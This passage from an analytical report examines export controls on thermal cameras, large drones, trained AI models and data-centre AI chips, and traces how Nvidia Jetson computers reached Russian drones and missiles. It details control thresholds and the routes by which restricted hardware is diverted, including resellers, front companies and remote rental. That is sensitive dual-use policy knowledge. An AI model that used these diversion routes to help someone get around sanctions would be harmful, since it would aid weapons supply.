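The best-known limit on the cheaper cameras, whose detectors work without cooling, is the frame rate. Wassenaar's members have long exempted many models that produce no more than nine images a second, or one every 111 milliseconds. The slow rate hardly matters to a surveyor looking for heat leaks, but it makes a moving vehicle harder to hit.

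The number of elements in a camera's detector affects how far away it can distinguish a vehicle from a warm rock. In 2009 the United States dropped the licence requirement for many sales to friendly countries of civilian cameras with up to 111,000 elements and 60 images a second. A detector of 384 by 288 elements has 110,592, just under the limit, while the next common size, 640 by 512, has 327,680. Both limits have conditions and exceptions that an exporter would have to check in the latest lists.

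Thermal cameras are a somewhat better chokepoint than small drones, because making the detector takes a specialised factory and an ordinary daylight camera can't replace a thermal one at night. But Chinese companies make these detectors in large numbers, and firefighters, hunters and building inspectors buy the cameras. Some manufacturers sell the same camera in a version that captures nine images per second and a faster one, so the difference between an exempt model and a listed one can be little more than a setting. The exporter usually has no control over a camera after it is sold.

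### Looser US rules for large drones

The lists have the most leverage over large drones. Few countries can make an aircraft like the Global Hawk, it is easy to tell apart from consumer products, and its owner needs spare parts and technical support for years. The United States has nevertheless loosened its interpretation of the MTCR for such aircraft several times.

In July 2020 the first Trump administration announced that it would treat Category I drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour as Category II. Most large surveillance drones are slower than that, including the Global Hawk at about 575, so the presumption of refusal no longer applied to them. The United States had earlier proposed a speed threshold to the other MTCR members, but they did not agree to it. In January 2025 the Biden administration allowed more flexible review of Category I exports to close partners. The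 second Trump administration went further in September 2025, saying it would treat large military drones more like crewed aircraft, which the MTCR does not cover.

A Federal Register rule of 20 January 2026 then allowed US companies to export civilian drones covered by the control-list entry for shorter flights to most Wassenaar members without a licence. Previously, only exports to Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom were licence-free. Companies can export long-range cargo drones and crop sprayers to a smaller group of allies under a licence exception that requires notification and reporting, but the exception still excludes any drone that can carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres. BIS argues that consumers can now buy capabilities that once gave armies an advantage, and that foreign companies already sell the drones with shorter flight times.

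There is a reasonable case for treating slow drones as outside Category I of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). Chinese companies have sold large armed drones to governments that the United States turned down, with no American conditions on their use. If the United States makes the sale, it can at least withhold spare parts and maintenance later. The objection is that the MTCR depends on restraint that nobody can enforce. If one member can decide that slow aircraft fall outside Category I, another member, such as Russia, can find reasons for its own exception.

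### Russia's veto and the lists outside Wassenaar

Russia has a vote in the Wassenaar Arrangement on what other countries should control, including goods that its own arms industry wants. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, writes that a Russian veto kept several proposed additions off the list. Members still met in Vienna on 3 and 4 December 2025 and updated the lists, according to the Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). SIPRI describes the changes that the regimes still make as incremental.

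Like-minded governments have therefore begun adding the blocked items to their own lists. In September 2024 the United States introduced controls on quantum computers, advanced chipmaking equipment and some metal 3D printers, with a licence exemption for countries that adopted equivalent rules. The EU made similar additions in its November 2025 annex. Mondaq's *European Commission revises dual use list* names quantum computing, semiconductor manufacturing, biosecurity and advanced materials as the main areas, and says the update brings the EU closer to existing US rules.

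Control lists agreed among like-minded countries avoid the Russian veto, since a government can always control its own exports. They do less to control drones, because the new entries mostly cover advanced technology and factory equipment. Such controls can limit a country's ability to make modern chips but have little effect on a workshop that buys finished ones. China, the most important country for cheap drones, also does not take part in these lists and uses its own to decide which drones and parts need a licence.

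Separate lists can also differ in wording and timing, which makes it harder for exporters to know what they may sell and encourages buyers to seek the most permissive supplier. A few governments may be enough to control exports of chipmaking machines, because most of the suppliers are in a handful of allied countries, but small motors and thermal cameras have too many sources for that.

### Software and trained models

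An AI model is harder to list than a camera because the lists use an older definition of software. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) defines software as one or more programs, and a program as a sequence of instructions. A trained network is mostly numbers rather than instructions, so it might instead count as "technology", the term for information needed to develop, produce or use a listed item. But a model that recognises trucks in images from a small drone may not relate to any listed item.

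The lists also exempt software "in the public domain", meaning software that anyone may pass on without restriction. Russian developers adapt published models, so this exemption covers much of their starting material. Adapted guidance software could still be controlled in some cases. The MTCR lists software that coordinates several subsystems if it is specially designed or modified for use in a drone with a range of 300 kilometres or more. That entry would not cover the same software in an FPV drone.

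Before the current wave of controls, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker argued in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that AI systems contain no distinctive hardware or software that governments could restrict without also restricting ordinary computing. They thought existing controls already covered many of the components. They saw the data an AI system learns from as its distinguishing feature, so they proposed extending the restrictions on data useful for surveillance and targeting, some of which US munitions controls may already cover. They also criticised thresholds based on training computation, partly because these miss narrow military models.

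The MTCR annex has entries for gyroscopes, satellite navigation receivers, flight controls and computers, but the computer entry is narrow. It applies only to computers designed or modified for Category I systems, and only if they are ruggedised, hardened against radiation or built to run continuously from below −45 to above +55 degrees Celsius. A general-purpose module in a small attack drone is not covered, even if it tolerates those temperatures, because it was not designed or modified for a Category I system. Chip performance thresholds in US rules also target larger systems, in this case data-centre processors.

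Restricting data would be difficult as well. Secret radar recordings are easy to distinguish from public material, but pictures of tanks are widely available online. The software in the Molniya that struck Zaporizhzhia was reportedly trained in virtual reality, and an army at war collects new footage every day. The proposal is more promising for the personal data that most concerned Khlaaf and colleagues, such as location records that could help put someone on a target list. Brokers sell such data in bulk, and governments can regulate those brokers.

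The United States briefly tried to put AI models themselves on its export control list. A rule issued in January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless the weights were published. That threshold was too high to cover a small vision model. In May 2025 the government announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it.

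### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Separate talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons address whether a machine may select its own target. The treaty has 128 member states and also works by consensus. On the night of 4 September 2026, its expert group finished negotiating basic elements for defining autonomous weapons and their use, according to the Permanent Representation of Italy to the Conference on Disarmament (2026).

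A conference in Geneva then had to decide what to do with them. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that seven countries, among them Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations. On 21 November the conference agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. Russia had rejected the word "negotiate", according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Governments can now begin drafting, but they have not settled whether the result will be binding.

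The decision leaves the content of the instrument open, so it creates no duty to control parts. The expert group's earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers complete weapons and has no rule on selling their computers, cameras or motors separately. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. The draft would bar states from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring such systems if they cannot comply with the laws of war, apart from small numbers for training and countermeasures.

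Such a prohibition could still support an end-use control on ordinary cameras meant for a prohibited weapon. Exporters would find this control hard to apply, because whether an attack is lawful depends heavily on where and how an army uses the weapon. A drone that attacks any vehicle it finds might be lawful over an empty stretch of front line but unlawful in a town.

The draft also says that states should ensure they can deactivate these weapons in time, or equip them with a mechanism to destroy or disable themselves. This would give the army using a drone some control over it after launch, but not the supplier of the drone's computer. Extending the instrument to components would need the consent of Russia, which depends on imported components.

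## US export controls on data-centre AI chips

A government can license its own exports without anyone else's consent, and since October 2022 the United States has used that power heavily on the chips that train large AI models. These chips are a stronger chokepoint than small drones or cheap thermal cameras because few companies can make them and officials can tell them apart from most civilian electronics. Their weakness as a chokepoint is that the software in an attack drone hardly depends on them.

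### From the first rule to the remote-access rule

The rule of 7 October 2022 required a licence to sell chips to China if they combined high performance with fast connections to other chips. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) quotes the rule's stated aims, which included hindering China's military modernisation and its development of nuclear weapons. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, responded by making versions for China with slower connections. A year later BIS stopped considering connection speed and replaced the first thresholds with simpler ones, published in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Federal Register, 2023).

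Since November 2023 exporters have also needed a licence to sell these chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. BIS restated this requirement in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026). The January 2025 rule on model weights, which the Trump administration never enforced, would also have required licences for AI chips worldwide. In January 2026 BIS relaxed its policy on sales to China, and in November it tightened the rules on other countries and on renting chips remotely.

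### Total processing performance

Entry 3A090 of the US control list covers the chips, and entry 4A090 covers computers that contain them. Both depend mainly on total processing performance (TPP), which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that a chip can perform each second. Each of these operations multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The industry counts that as two operations, so "2 × MacTOPS" is normally the speed on the data sheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies. If a chip contains several processors, the exporter adds up their scores. If it can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. A chip that performs 600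 trillion 8-bit operations a second has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second.

The main threshold is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. A second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. It stops buyers from getting round the main threshold by using several smaller chips of the same quality. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 is listed if its density is at least 3.2, as is one with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6. The entry excludes chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centres.

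Nvidia often advertises speeds twice as high as those BIS counts. These are for what Nvidia calls sparse performance, in which the chip skips half of the multiplications in a network whose zeros follow a fixed pattern. BIS counts dense performance, in which the chip does every multiplication. The table applies the formula to figures from Nvidia's data sheets, with speeds in trillions of operations a second.

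| Product | Advertised speed (sparse) | Dense speed | Bit length | TPP | Share of 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200, data-centre chip | 3,958 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 330% |
| Jetson Orin NX, 16 GB | 100 | 50 | 8 | 400 | 8% |
| Jetson Thor, T5000 | 2,070 | 1,035 | 4 | 4,140 | 86% |

The Orin NX is a module smaller than a bank card. A later software update lets it draw more power and raises its advertised speed to 157 trillion operations a second, which gives a TPP of 628, still only 13 per cent of the threshold. Lowering the threshold far enough to include it would also cover many ordinary laptops. Microsoft, for example, requires laptops with its Copilot+ label to have an AI processor that performs at least 40 trillion operations a second, which at 8 bits is a TPP of 320, not counting the graphics chip.

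Thor, which Nvidia sells for robots and other machines, comes much closer. A successor 16 per cent faster would reach 4,800. If BIS counted sparse performance, Thor would be at 8,280.

Jetson Thor is off the list only because products outside data centres are excluded. Without that exclusion, its chip would need an area of almost 2,600 square millimetres to fall below the density limits, about three times the largest that current lithography machines can print in one piece. Congress may keep the exclusion, since a text before the House Rules Committee (2026) also leaves out chips not designed or marketed for data centres. If a later Jetson passes the total processing performance threshold of 4,800, it may still qualify for a licence exception that BIS reserves for products outside data centres.

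Thor can draw up to 130 watts, more than some whole drones in the standard class use, so it suits vehicles, ground robots and larger aircraft. A small attack drone can use a module such as the Orin NX, which would have to be 12 times faster than its original rating to reach the threshold.

### Who needs a licence now

The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sets out the rules that took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters need a licence to send listed chips to countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and to countries that raise other security or missile concerns. BIS extended the requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. Exporters can sell to US companies in those five countries without a licence if they report the sales.

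The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows officials to consider sales to China case by case if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 meets both conditions. The company's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so officials refuse those sales by default.

Several conditions apply to exports of the H200 to China. The exporter must show that the exports will not delay American customers' orders, and an independent US laboratory must test samples from each shipment. Nvidia's total H200 shipments to China cannot exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. The buyer must also screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

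Before November 2026, export rules did not stop data centres abroad from renting computing power to Chinese companies. BIS had decided in 2009 that supplying computing capacity over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide companies from arms-embargoed countries with more than 12 million TPP in total, equivalent to about 758 H200s. Data centres that already supply this much have 90 days to get a licence. Online shops and social media companies can still rent chips for their recommendation systems.

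Developers could do a lot of military work on narrow models without reaching the threshold. A company that rented eight H200s would use about one per cent of the permitted total, and eight are more than enough to train a small vision model. Sanctions or other end-use controls could still forbid the rental, but the data centre would have to know who the customer was to apply them.

Congress had not enacted any of this in 2026 as of 9 December. The annual defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), still needed final votes. It contains three measures on chip exports, according to *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026), from the South Korean newspaper 부산일보 (Busan Ilbo).

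The proposed AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a role in decisions on AI chip sales to China and other countries of concern. Lawfare, a publication on national-security law, compares this to congressional oversight of arms sales. A July summary from the Office of Senator Banks (2026) describes a version that would ban sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips to those countries for 18 months, down from two years in an earlier draft. The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, and the Chip Security Act concerns checks on chips' location after sale.

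### Nvidia, TSMC and ASML

The controls work as well as they do because a few companies dominate several stages of the supply chain. Nvidia designs most of the world's data-centre AI chips but does not manufacture them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all of Nvidia's. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply most of the high-bandwidth memory these chips use. TSMC prints the finest circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines sold only by ASML in the Netherlands.

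The United States can require a licence for a chip that never enters the country. Under the foreign direct product rule, it claims jurisdiction over some foreign-made goods because companies used American technology or equipment to make them. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) extended this approach, and the bureau also added high-bandwidth memory to entry 3A090.

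BIS also makes chip factories do some of the checking. A factory that uses an advanced process must presume that a processor it makes belongs under 3A090 and is meant for a data centre. It can overcome the presumption, for example, by relying on an approved designer's data sheet or showing that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The November 2026 rule removed some of these options for designers in restricted countries. Checking orders at the factory is a much more practical way to find suspicious ones than searching parcels, because a designer has very few factories to choose from.

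The United States still depends on its allies. It can't require a licence for a Dutch machine that contains too little American technology to fall under its rules, so it has to persuade the Dutch government to refuse the sale. Allies also have factories in China to protect. Busan Ilbo reports that the defence bill would exempt foreign companies' existing plants there, including those of Samsung and SK Hynix, from its new equipment controls.

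Control over extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, the narrowest part of this chain, does little to restrict small drones. Samsung made the Orin chip with an older process that does not use extreme ultraviolet light, and Chinese factories have made chips of a similar or newer generation with older lithography machines. Developing a replacement for an ASML machine could take China many years, but a Chinese company could design and produce a substitute for the Orin NX much sooner. The company would also need software that drone engineers were willing to use.

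### What military software needs from a data centre

BIS justifies its controls partly by arguing that large amounts of computing power can train and run models that help to develop weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons, or support cyber operations (*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). This is plausible for large general-purpose models, which could help an army to write code, plan production or search through intelligence reports while running only in a data centre.

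The software that guides a drone needs much less computing power. A small object detector, of the kind used on phones, might take ten billion operations to process an image. At 30 images a second, that is 0.3 trillion operations a second, or less than one per cent of the Orin NX's dense speed. Real programs use a processor less efficiently than this calculation assumes, but the chip still has plenty of spare capacity.

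Training the detector takes more computation, but developers rarely have to start from scratch. CSIS lists YOLO, a family of openly available object detectors, among the models that Russian developers adapt for military use. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that Ukrainian engineers also build on existing vision models to save time and money.

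Open-weight models, which anyone can download, weaken the controls even for large models. Bondar found that Russia builds its military and government applications on Llama from the United States, Mistral from France, and Qwen and DeepSeek from China. The companies that released these models have already paid for the most expensive part of the training, and restricting chip exports cannot undo the release.

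Running such a model still takes hardware, but far less of it. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, which occupy 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each. A server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes of GPU memory, so one diverted server could run the model. Smaller versions of Llama and Qwen fit on a desktop computer. An army that wanted to give an assistant to thousands of staff officers would need many more servers, and a shortage of chips could still hinder it.

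Russia has little computing power by international standards. Bondar reports that under its national AI strategy, Russia aims to increase capacity from 0.073 exaflop to 1 exaflop (a million trillion calculations a second) by 2030. If these figures refer to 16-bit calculations, the starting capacity equals that of about 74 H200 chips. If they refer to 64-bit calculations, which supercomputer rankings use, it equals that of about 1,100. Either number is far smaller than the 20,000 chips in the cluster that Sastry and colleagues used as an example.

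This shortage has not kept Russia from using AI in combat. T-invariant's *“Sovereign” Means Military* (2025) reports that Russia is falling behind in supercomputers and large language models, and is prioritising military uses that need less computing power. Supporters of the controls could fairly answer that Russia might have done more with better access, and Russia's own strategy acknowledges that its computing resources are limited. But its main sacrifice has been the development of its own large models, and it still has onboard guidance.

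### Whether the controls hold China back

The case for the controls is much stronger when the target is China's capacity to develop large models. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's comparison of AI chips to uranium works best for projects that need thousands of chips. A buyer who gets only a tenth of the chips needed for a large training run must wait roughly ten times as long for it to finish, and by then the model may be out of date.

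China seems to be short of chips. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy than Nvidia's for the same work.

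The estimate compares two sites rather than two countries, and China might spread its chips over more places. It also can't separate the effect of the chip rules from that of the restrictions on chipmaking machines. Huawei's low output suggests that the machine restrictions are responsible, in which case ASML's monopoly may limit China more than the TPP thresholds do.

*Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) argued against the controls on the grounds that Chinese laboratories were obtaining restricted chips and learning to do more with permitted ones. Its main example was Hunyuan-Large, a model from the Chinese company Tencent that ran on the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The H20 performs 148 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which one of the density limits begins.

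Later events support part of their argument. In December 2024 DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. The H800 is a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower connections between chips, and it was legal to sell to China until the October 2023 rule. V3 was good enough for Russian developers to adopt models from its family alongside Llama, so careful engineering can evidently make up for a good deal of missing hardware.

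But *Whack-a-Chip* does not show that the number of chips has stopped mattering. A laboratory with 2,000 chips can train a strong model, but one with 200,000 can also run many more experiments and serve many more customers. Chinese companies can be close behind in the quality of their best models and still far behind in how much AI they can run. Quality matters more to a foreign army that only wants to download a model.

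American and Chinese policies now make the effect harder to measure. The United States lets officials approve sales of chips with more than three times the TPP of the main threshold, on the grounds that American leadership in AI benefits national security. Supporters of such sales hope that Chinese companies will keep relying on American technology. Lawfare notes that China has both approved imports of these chips and throttled them. Chinese companies are short of computing power, so the government is presumably throttling imports to protect demand for domestic chips, which the American controls have given it a good reason to do.

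### Smuggling cases

Prosecutions show that substantial numbers of restricted chips have reached China, but not how many in total. The table lists three cases and their status in May 2026, according to Gerut. The allegations come from prosecutors, and none of the cases had reached a verdict by then.

| Case | Alleged scale | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A co-founder of the server maker Supermicro | A scheme worth $2.5 billion to send servers to China | He pleaded not guilty |
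| A front company in Florida | 400 Nvidia A100 chips sent to China | Police also stopped 10 supercomputers and 50 H200s |
| Three business partners in the United States | Orders for 750 servers, worth $170 million, and then for 500 more | Both orders failed |

The first case is far larger than the other two. At the average price in the failed $170 million order, $2.5 billion would buy about 11,000 servers, although the models and prices may have differed. In the third case, a supplier's own compliance checks stopped the first order, which is some evidence that the licensing system works when a seller checks the buyer carefully.

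US policymakers are scrutinising Megaspeed, a company that reportedly made deals worth $12 billion for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang testified that he now believes smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips, according to *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (PBS News, 2026). Huang said Nvidia had complied with export controls.

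Companies further up the supply chain have paid the largest penalties. In February 2026 BIS announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials, which had shipped chipmaking equipment worth $126 million to China through a South Korean subsidiary. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, agreed in July 2025 to pay $95 million and admitted that employees had transferred technology to a Chinese university. Large, established firms are easier to investigate than a trading company that may exist for only a few months.

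BIS has asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for the 2027 financial year, which would double the workforce for export controls. More investigators would help, but most cases take years to build, and the diverted chips keep working in the meantime. Nvidia says it does not service or support diverted systems. This may seriously hinder the operator of a large cluster, which needs repairs and software updates, but affect somebody with a few servers much less.

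The 400 A100s in the Florida case illustrate what a modest shipment can do. Each chip can perform 312 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second. If the buyer achieved 40 per cent of that speed, the 400 chips would take about six years to train a model on the scale of GPT-4, at roughly 10²⁵ operations. They could complete 10²³ operations, more than AlphaFold 2 needed, in 23 days.

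## Nvidia Jetson computers in Russian drones and missiles

A diverted data-centre chip can train the software for a drone, but the drone needs a small computer to run it. Ukrainian examiners have found one such computer, the Nvidia Jetson, in several Russian weapons. The Jetson is a general-purpose product that falls outside the US performance limits on AI chips. Companies can sell it freely in most of the world but not to Russia, so these finds show how a destination control works on a cheap product with a large civilian market.

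### What a Jetson is and who buys it

A Jetson is a small board with a conventional processor, a graphics processor and memory, so it can run a neural network on its own. NVIDIA's entry model, the Jetson Orin Nano Super Developer Kit, costs $249. Manufacturers usually buy the bare module instead and plug it into a carrier board, which supplies power and connects it to cameras. *俄巡航导弹惊现AI芯片！英伟达回应* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that a German shop sells the faster Orin NX module for €685 including tax. The article puts annual sales of the Orin NX at hundreds of thousands or even millions.

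Nvidia describes the customers as students, developers and start-ups. A shop in Germany would struggle to tell a university's order of 20 modules for a robotics course from a drone workshop's order of 20, and neither buyer has to say what the modules are for.

Only Nvidia makes Jetsons, but several other companies, some of them Chinese, make small computers that can run the same kind of neural network. The Jetson's main advantage is its software, which lets engineers train a model on an ordinary Nvidia graphics card and move it to a Jetson with little rewriting. To use another maker's chip, they would have to convert the model and test the drone again, which would probably take a competent team months rather than years.

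### The finds, from the Lancet to the S-71M

Ukrainian specialists found an older model, the Jetson TX2, when they took apart a captured Lancet. Sundries' *Russian kamikaze drone “Lancet” equipped with NVIDIA Jetson TX2 computer* reports that the same drone contained a programmable Xilinx chip, also American, and many unlabeled parts. The table lists this find and later ones.

| Weapon | Nvidia computer | When examiners published it | What it does in the weapon |
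|---|---|---|---|
| Lancet attack drone | Jetson TX2, later other Jetson-based modules | An early teardown, then March 2026 | An operator guides the drone, with some automatic targeting under development |
| ZALA 421-16E reconnaissance drone | Jetson TX2 | By January 2026 | Probably image analysis |
| V2U attack drone | Jetson Orin | June 2025 | Image recognition |
| Geran-2 attack drone, MS001 version | Jetson Orin Nano Developer Kit | 27 June 2025 | Not established |
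| S-71M cruise missile | Jetson Orin | 12 August 2026 | Not established |

The hardware in the table is well documented. For example, Ukrainian military intelligence published a photograph and the exact product name of the Geran-2's computer in War & Sanctions' *Shahed-136 (GERAN-2) MS001* (2025). Less evidence supports claims about what the computers do. The claim that this Geran-2 finds its own targets comes largely from a Ukrainian major general's LinkedIn post, which Tom's Hardware reported. He was also complaining that Ukraine develops and buys drones too slowly, so he had a reason to stress the threat.

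A Jetson in a drone does not prove that the drone is autonomous. The Lancet carries one, but ArmyInform's *Ukraine’s Military Intelligence Releases Detailed Information on Russian Loitering Munitions* (2026) reports that an operator still guides it in real time and that its makers are trying to add automatic targeting. The same article says the Jetson in the Geran-2 suggests that Russia and Iran are modernising the drone together. That is speculation, since either country could have bought a $249 kit without the other.

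The S-71M, also called the Monochrome, is a new Russian air-launched missile. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia's new Monochrome missile* (2026) says only that the Jetson module "may indicate" the use of AI. A later HotHardware report, *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile*, cites analysts who think the Jetson probably processes images from a Chinese camera, the Honpho TS130C-01, to guide the missile in its final approach.

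But the agency had found that camera in a different weapon, the jet-powered Geran-4 drone. It announced 35 components from several weapons, and ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia’s New Monokhrom Missile* (2026) attributed all of them to the missile. The camera is therefore no evidence that the missile's Jetson does image recognition, though that is still a plausible use, since a Jetson would be an odd choice for simpler work.

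### The packaging date

凤凰网 reports that markings on the missile's module suggest the chip was packaged, or sealed in its protective case, in March 2025. Dovhaniuk's *A microcomputer was discovered in the new Russian Monochrome missile* gives the same month, citing the Ukrainian database, but HotHardware gives October 2025.

Both dates are about three years after the United States and its allies banned such sales to Russia, so the module cannot have come from pre-war stock. Its release date supports this. OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile* notes that Nvidia released this type of module, the Orin NX with 16 gigabytes of memory, in 2023, a year after closing its Russian offices.

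Nvidia said that second-hand Jetsons are available from many resellers. That is a possible source, but the timing is tight, because a second-hand module would have had to leave the factory, reach a first owner, pass to a Russian buyer, go into a missile and be found in the wreckage within 17 months, or within ten if HotHardware's date is right.

### What a teardown database can monitor

The finds come from a public catalogue on the War & Sanctions portal, which Ukrainian military intelligence runs. By 13 November 2026 it listed 6,377 components, about 1,000 more than in January, from 214 weapons (War & Sanctions, *Foreign components in weapons*). Ukraine's anti-corruption agency had a similar database, which it used to publish details of the Lancet's foreign navigation, optical and battery parts (NACP, 2024).

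A catalogue like this is probably the best public source for a government that wants to know whether its controls work, because a part from a crashed drone shows what reached a weapons factory, not just what traders declared to customs. Dates on the parts can distinguish new supplies from old stock, and photographs let outsiders check an identification. In its reply about the missile, Nvidia discussed Jetson Orin modules and did not dispute that the part was one.

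Ukraine has an interest in tighter sanctions and chooses what to publish and when, which is a reason to be more careful with its interpretations than with its photographs. A bigger limitation is that the catalogue records what examiners found in each weapon, not how many copies Russia bought. Ukrainian intelligence counts nine Nvidia components from drones and cruise missiles, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Yle probe finds 300+ firms shipped $108 million of Nvidia chips* (2026). That is about one in 700 of the catalogue's entries, but one entry may represent a single experimental drone or thousands of identical ones.

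Teardowns also don't show when export controls have worked. If a supplier refuses an order and the factory ships its drones without a Jetson, the wreckage looks like that of any other cheap drone.

### The CSIS count of 705 components

In her CSIS study, Bondar used this catalogue to trace the origin of the hardware for onboard AI. The entries for drones included 705 parts that an AI system needs: 118 sensors, 465 processors and 122 memory units. US companies made about 57 per cent of the processors, 69 per cent of the memory units and 38 per cent of the sensors, or roughly 390 parts in all. Swiss companies made more than a fifth of the processors. Chinese companies came second in sensors, with about 16 per cent, but made less than 9 per cent of all 705 parts.

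These shares are surprising because most accounts describe Russian drones as full of Chinese parts. Defence Blog, for example, reported that most of the V2U's foreign components came from China. Both findings can be true because Bondar left out motors, batteries and airframes, where Chinese suppliers are strong.

The count also assigns each part to the country where its maker has its headquarters, the only country the catalogue lists for it. Nvidia is American, so a Jetson counts as American, although Samsung made the Orin chip. The V2U's Jetson counts as American too, although it came inside a computer from Leetop, a Chinese company. The large Swiss share probably reflects STMicroelectronics, which has its head office in Geneva but most of its factories in other countries. Dovhaniuk seems to have read the headquarters label as a place of manufacture, and writes that the missile's module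 was made in the United States.

The location of a chipmaker's headquarters shows which government can most easily put pressure on the company, but it is a poor guide to where officials should look for a shipment. A chip from an American company found in a Russian drone may never have been in the United States, and its last legal seller may have been a shop in Asia.

Bondar counts anything that could in theory run AI as a processor. This includes the Jetson, but also ordinary controllers like those that keep a hobby drone level or manage a radio. Some of these controllers can run a tiny neural network, though few drone makers would use them to recognise a vehicle. She names only three drones with Jetsons in her data: a Shahed-136, a V2U and a ZALA 421-16E. The 57 per cent share she gives for American companies covers all these processors, so their share of the computers that run AI in Russian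 drones could be higher or lower. Bondar says that public evidence can't show how much these parts contribute to autonomy in combat.

The count does establish that Russia depends on companies within reach of US and allied law. The Ukrainian agency similarly estimates from its teardowns that Russia still can't fully replace foreign high-tech parts with its own (Levytska, 2026, *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile*).

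### Yle's customs investigation

In December 2026 the Finnish public broadcaster Yle reported, based on customs records, that Russian companies had bought more than €100 million (at least $108 million) of Nvidia products since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and that most of the products were on US and EU sanctions lists. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips*, more than 300 companies supplied the products, including firms in the United Arab Emirates, Thailand, Serbia and China. Most of these companies made only one such sale.

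Some of the goods passed through the EU. A Finnish company, Luminor, supplied Nvidia chips at least once to a sanctioned company in St Petersburg. Prosecutors have charged Luminor's chief executive with violating sanctions. The documents list a second Finnish company as a logistics intermediary for a shipment from Turkey. Its owner denies any violation and says EU customs authorities cleared all its shipments.

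Yle's total covers all Nvidia products, from gaming graphics cards to data-centre chips, not just Jetsons or products used in weapons. It is also probably too low. Bondar cites reports that Indian companies shipped servers to Russia containing $300 million of Nvidia chips and other advanced components, nearly three times Yle's total for all countries. Part of the difference may be that customs forms for servers can list the server's maker but not Nvidia.

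US investigators estimated that about $17 million of Nvidia hardware was diverted to Russia in 2023, according to TechSpot. Russia imported more than $1 billion of advanced chips from all makers that year, according to Bloomberg figures in ETN, a Finnish electronics publication. Nvidia's products are therefore a small part of the trade that officials have to police, and Jetsons are presumably a small part of Nvidia's share.

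### A hypothetical number of computers

No public figure exists for the number of Jetsons in Yle's total. If even just 1 per cent of the $108 million went on Jetson kits at $249 each, that $1.08 million would buy about 4,300 computers. The table repeats the calculation for larger shares and compares the results with the roughly 2,200 Molniya-2 drones that Russia reportedly launched in September 2025.

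| Assumed share of Yle's total | Value | Computers at $249 | Months of Molniya-2 launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.08 million | 4,300 | 2 |
| 5% | $5.4 million | 21,700 | 10 |
| 10% | $10.8 million | 43,400 | 20 |

The numbers are lower if the buyers paid more. At the German shop's pre-tax price for an Orin NX, 1 per cent would buy only about 1,700 modules. The many Molniyas that only track contrast don't need a Jetson.

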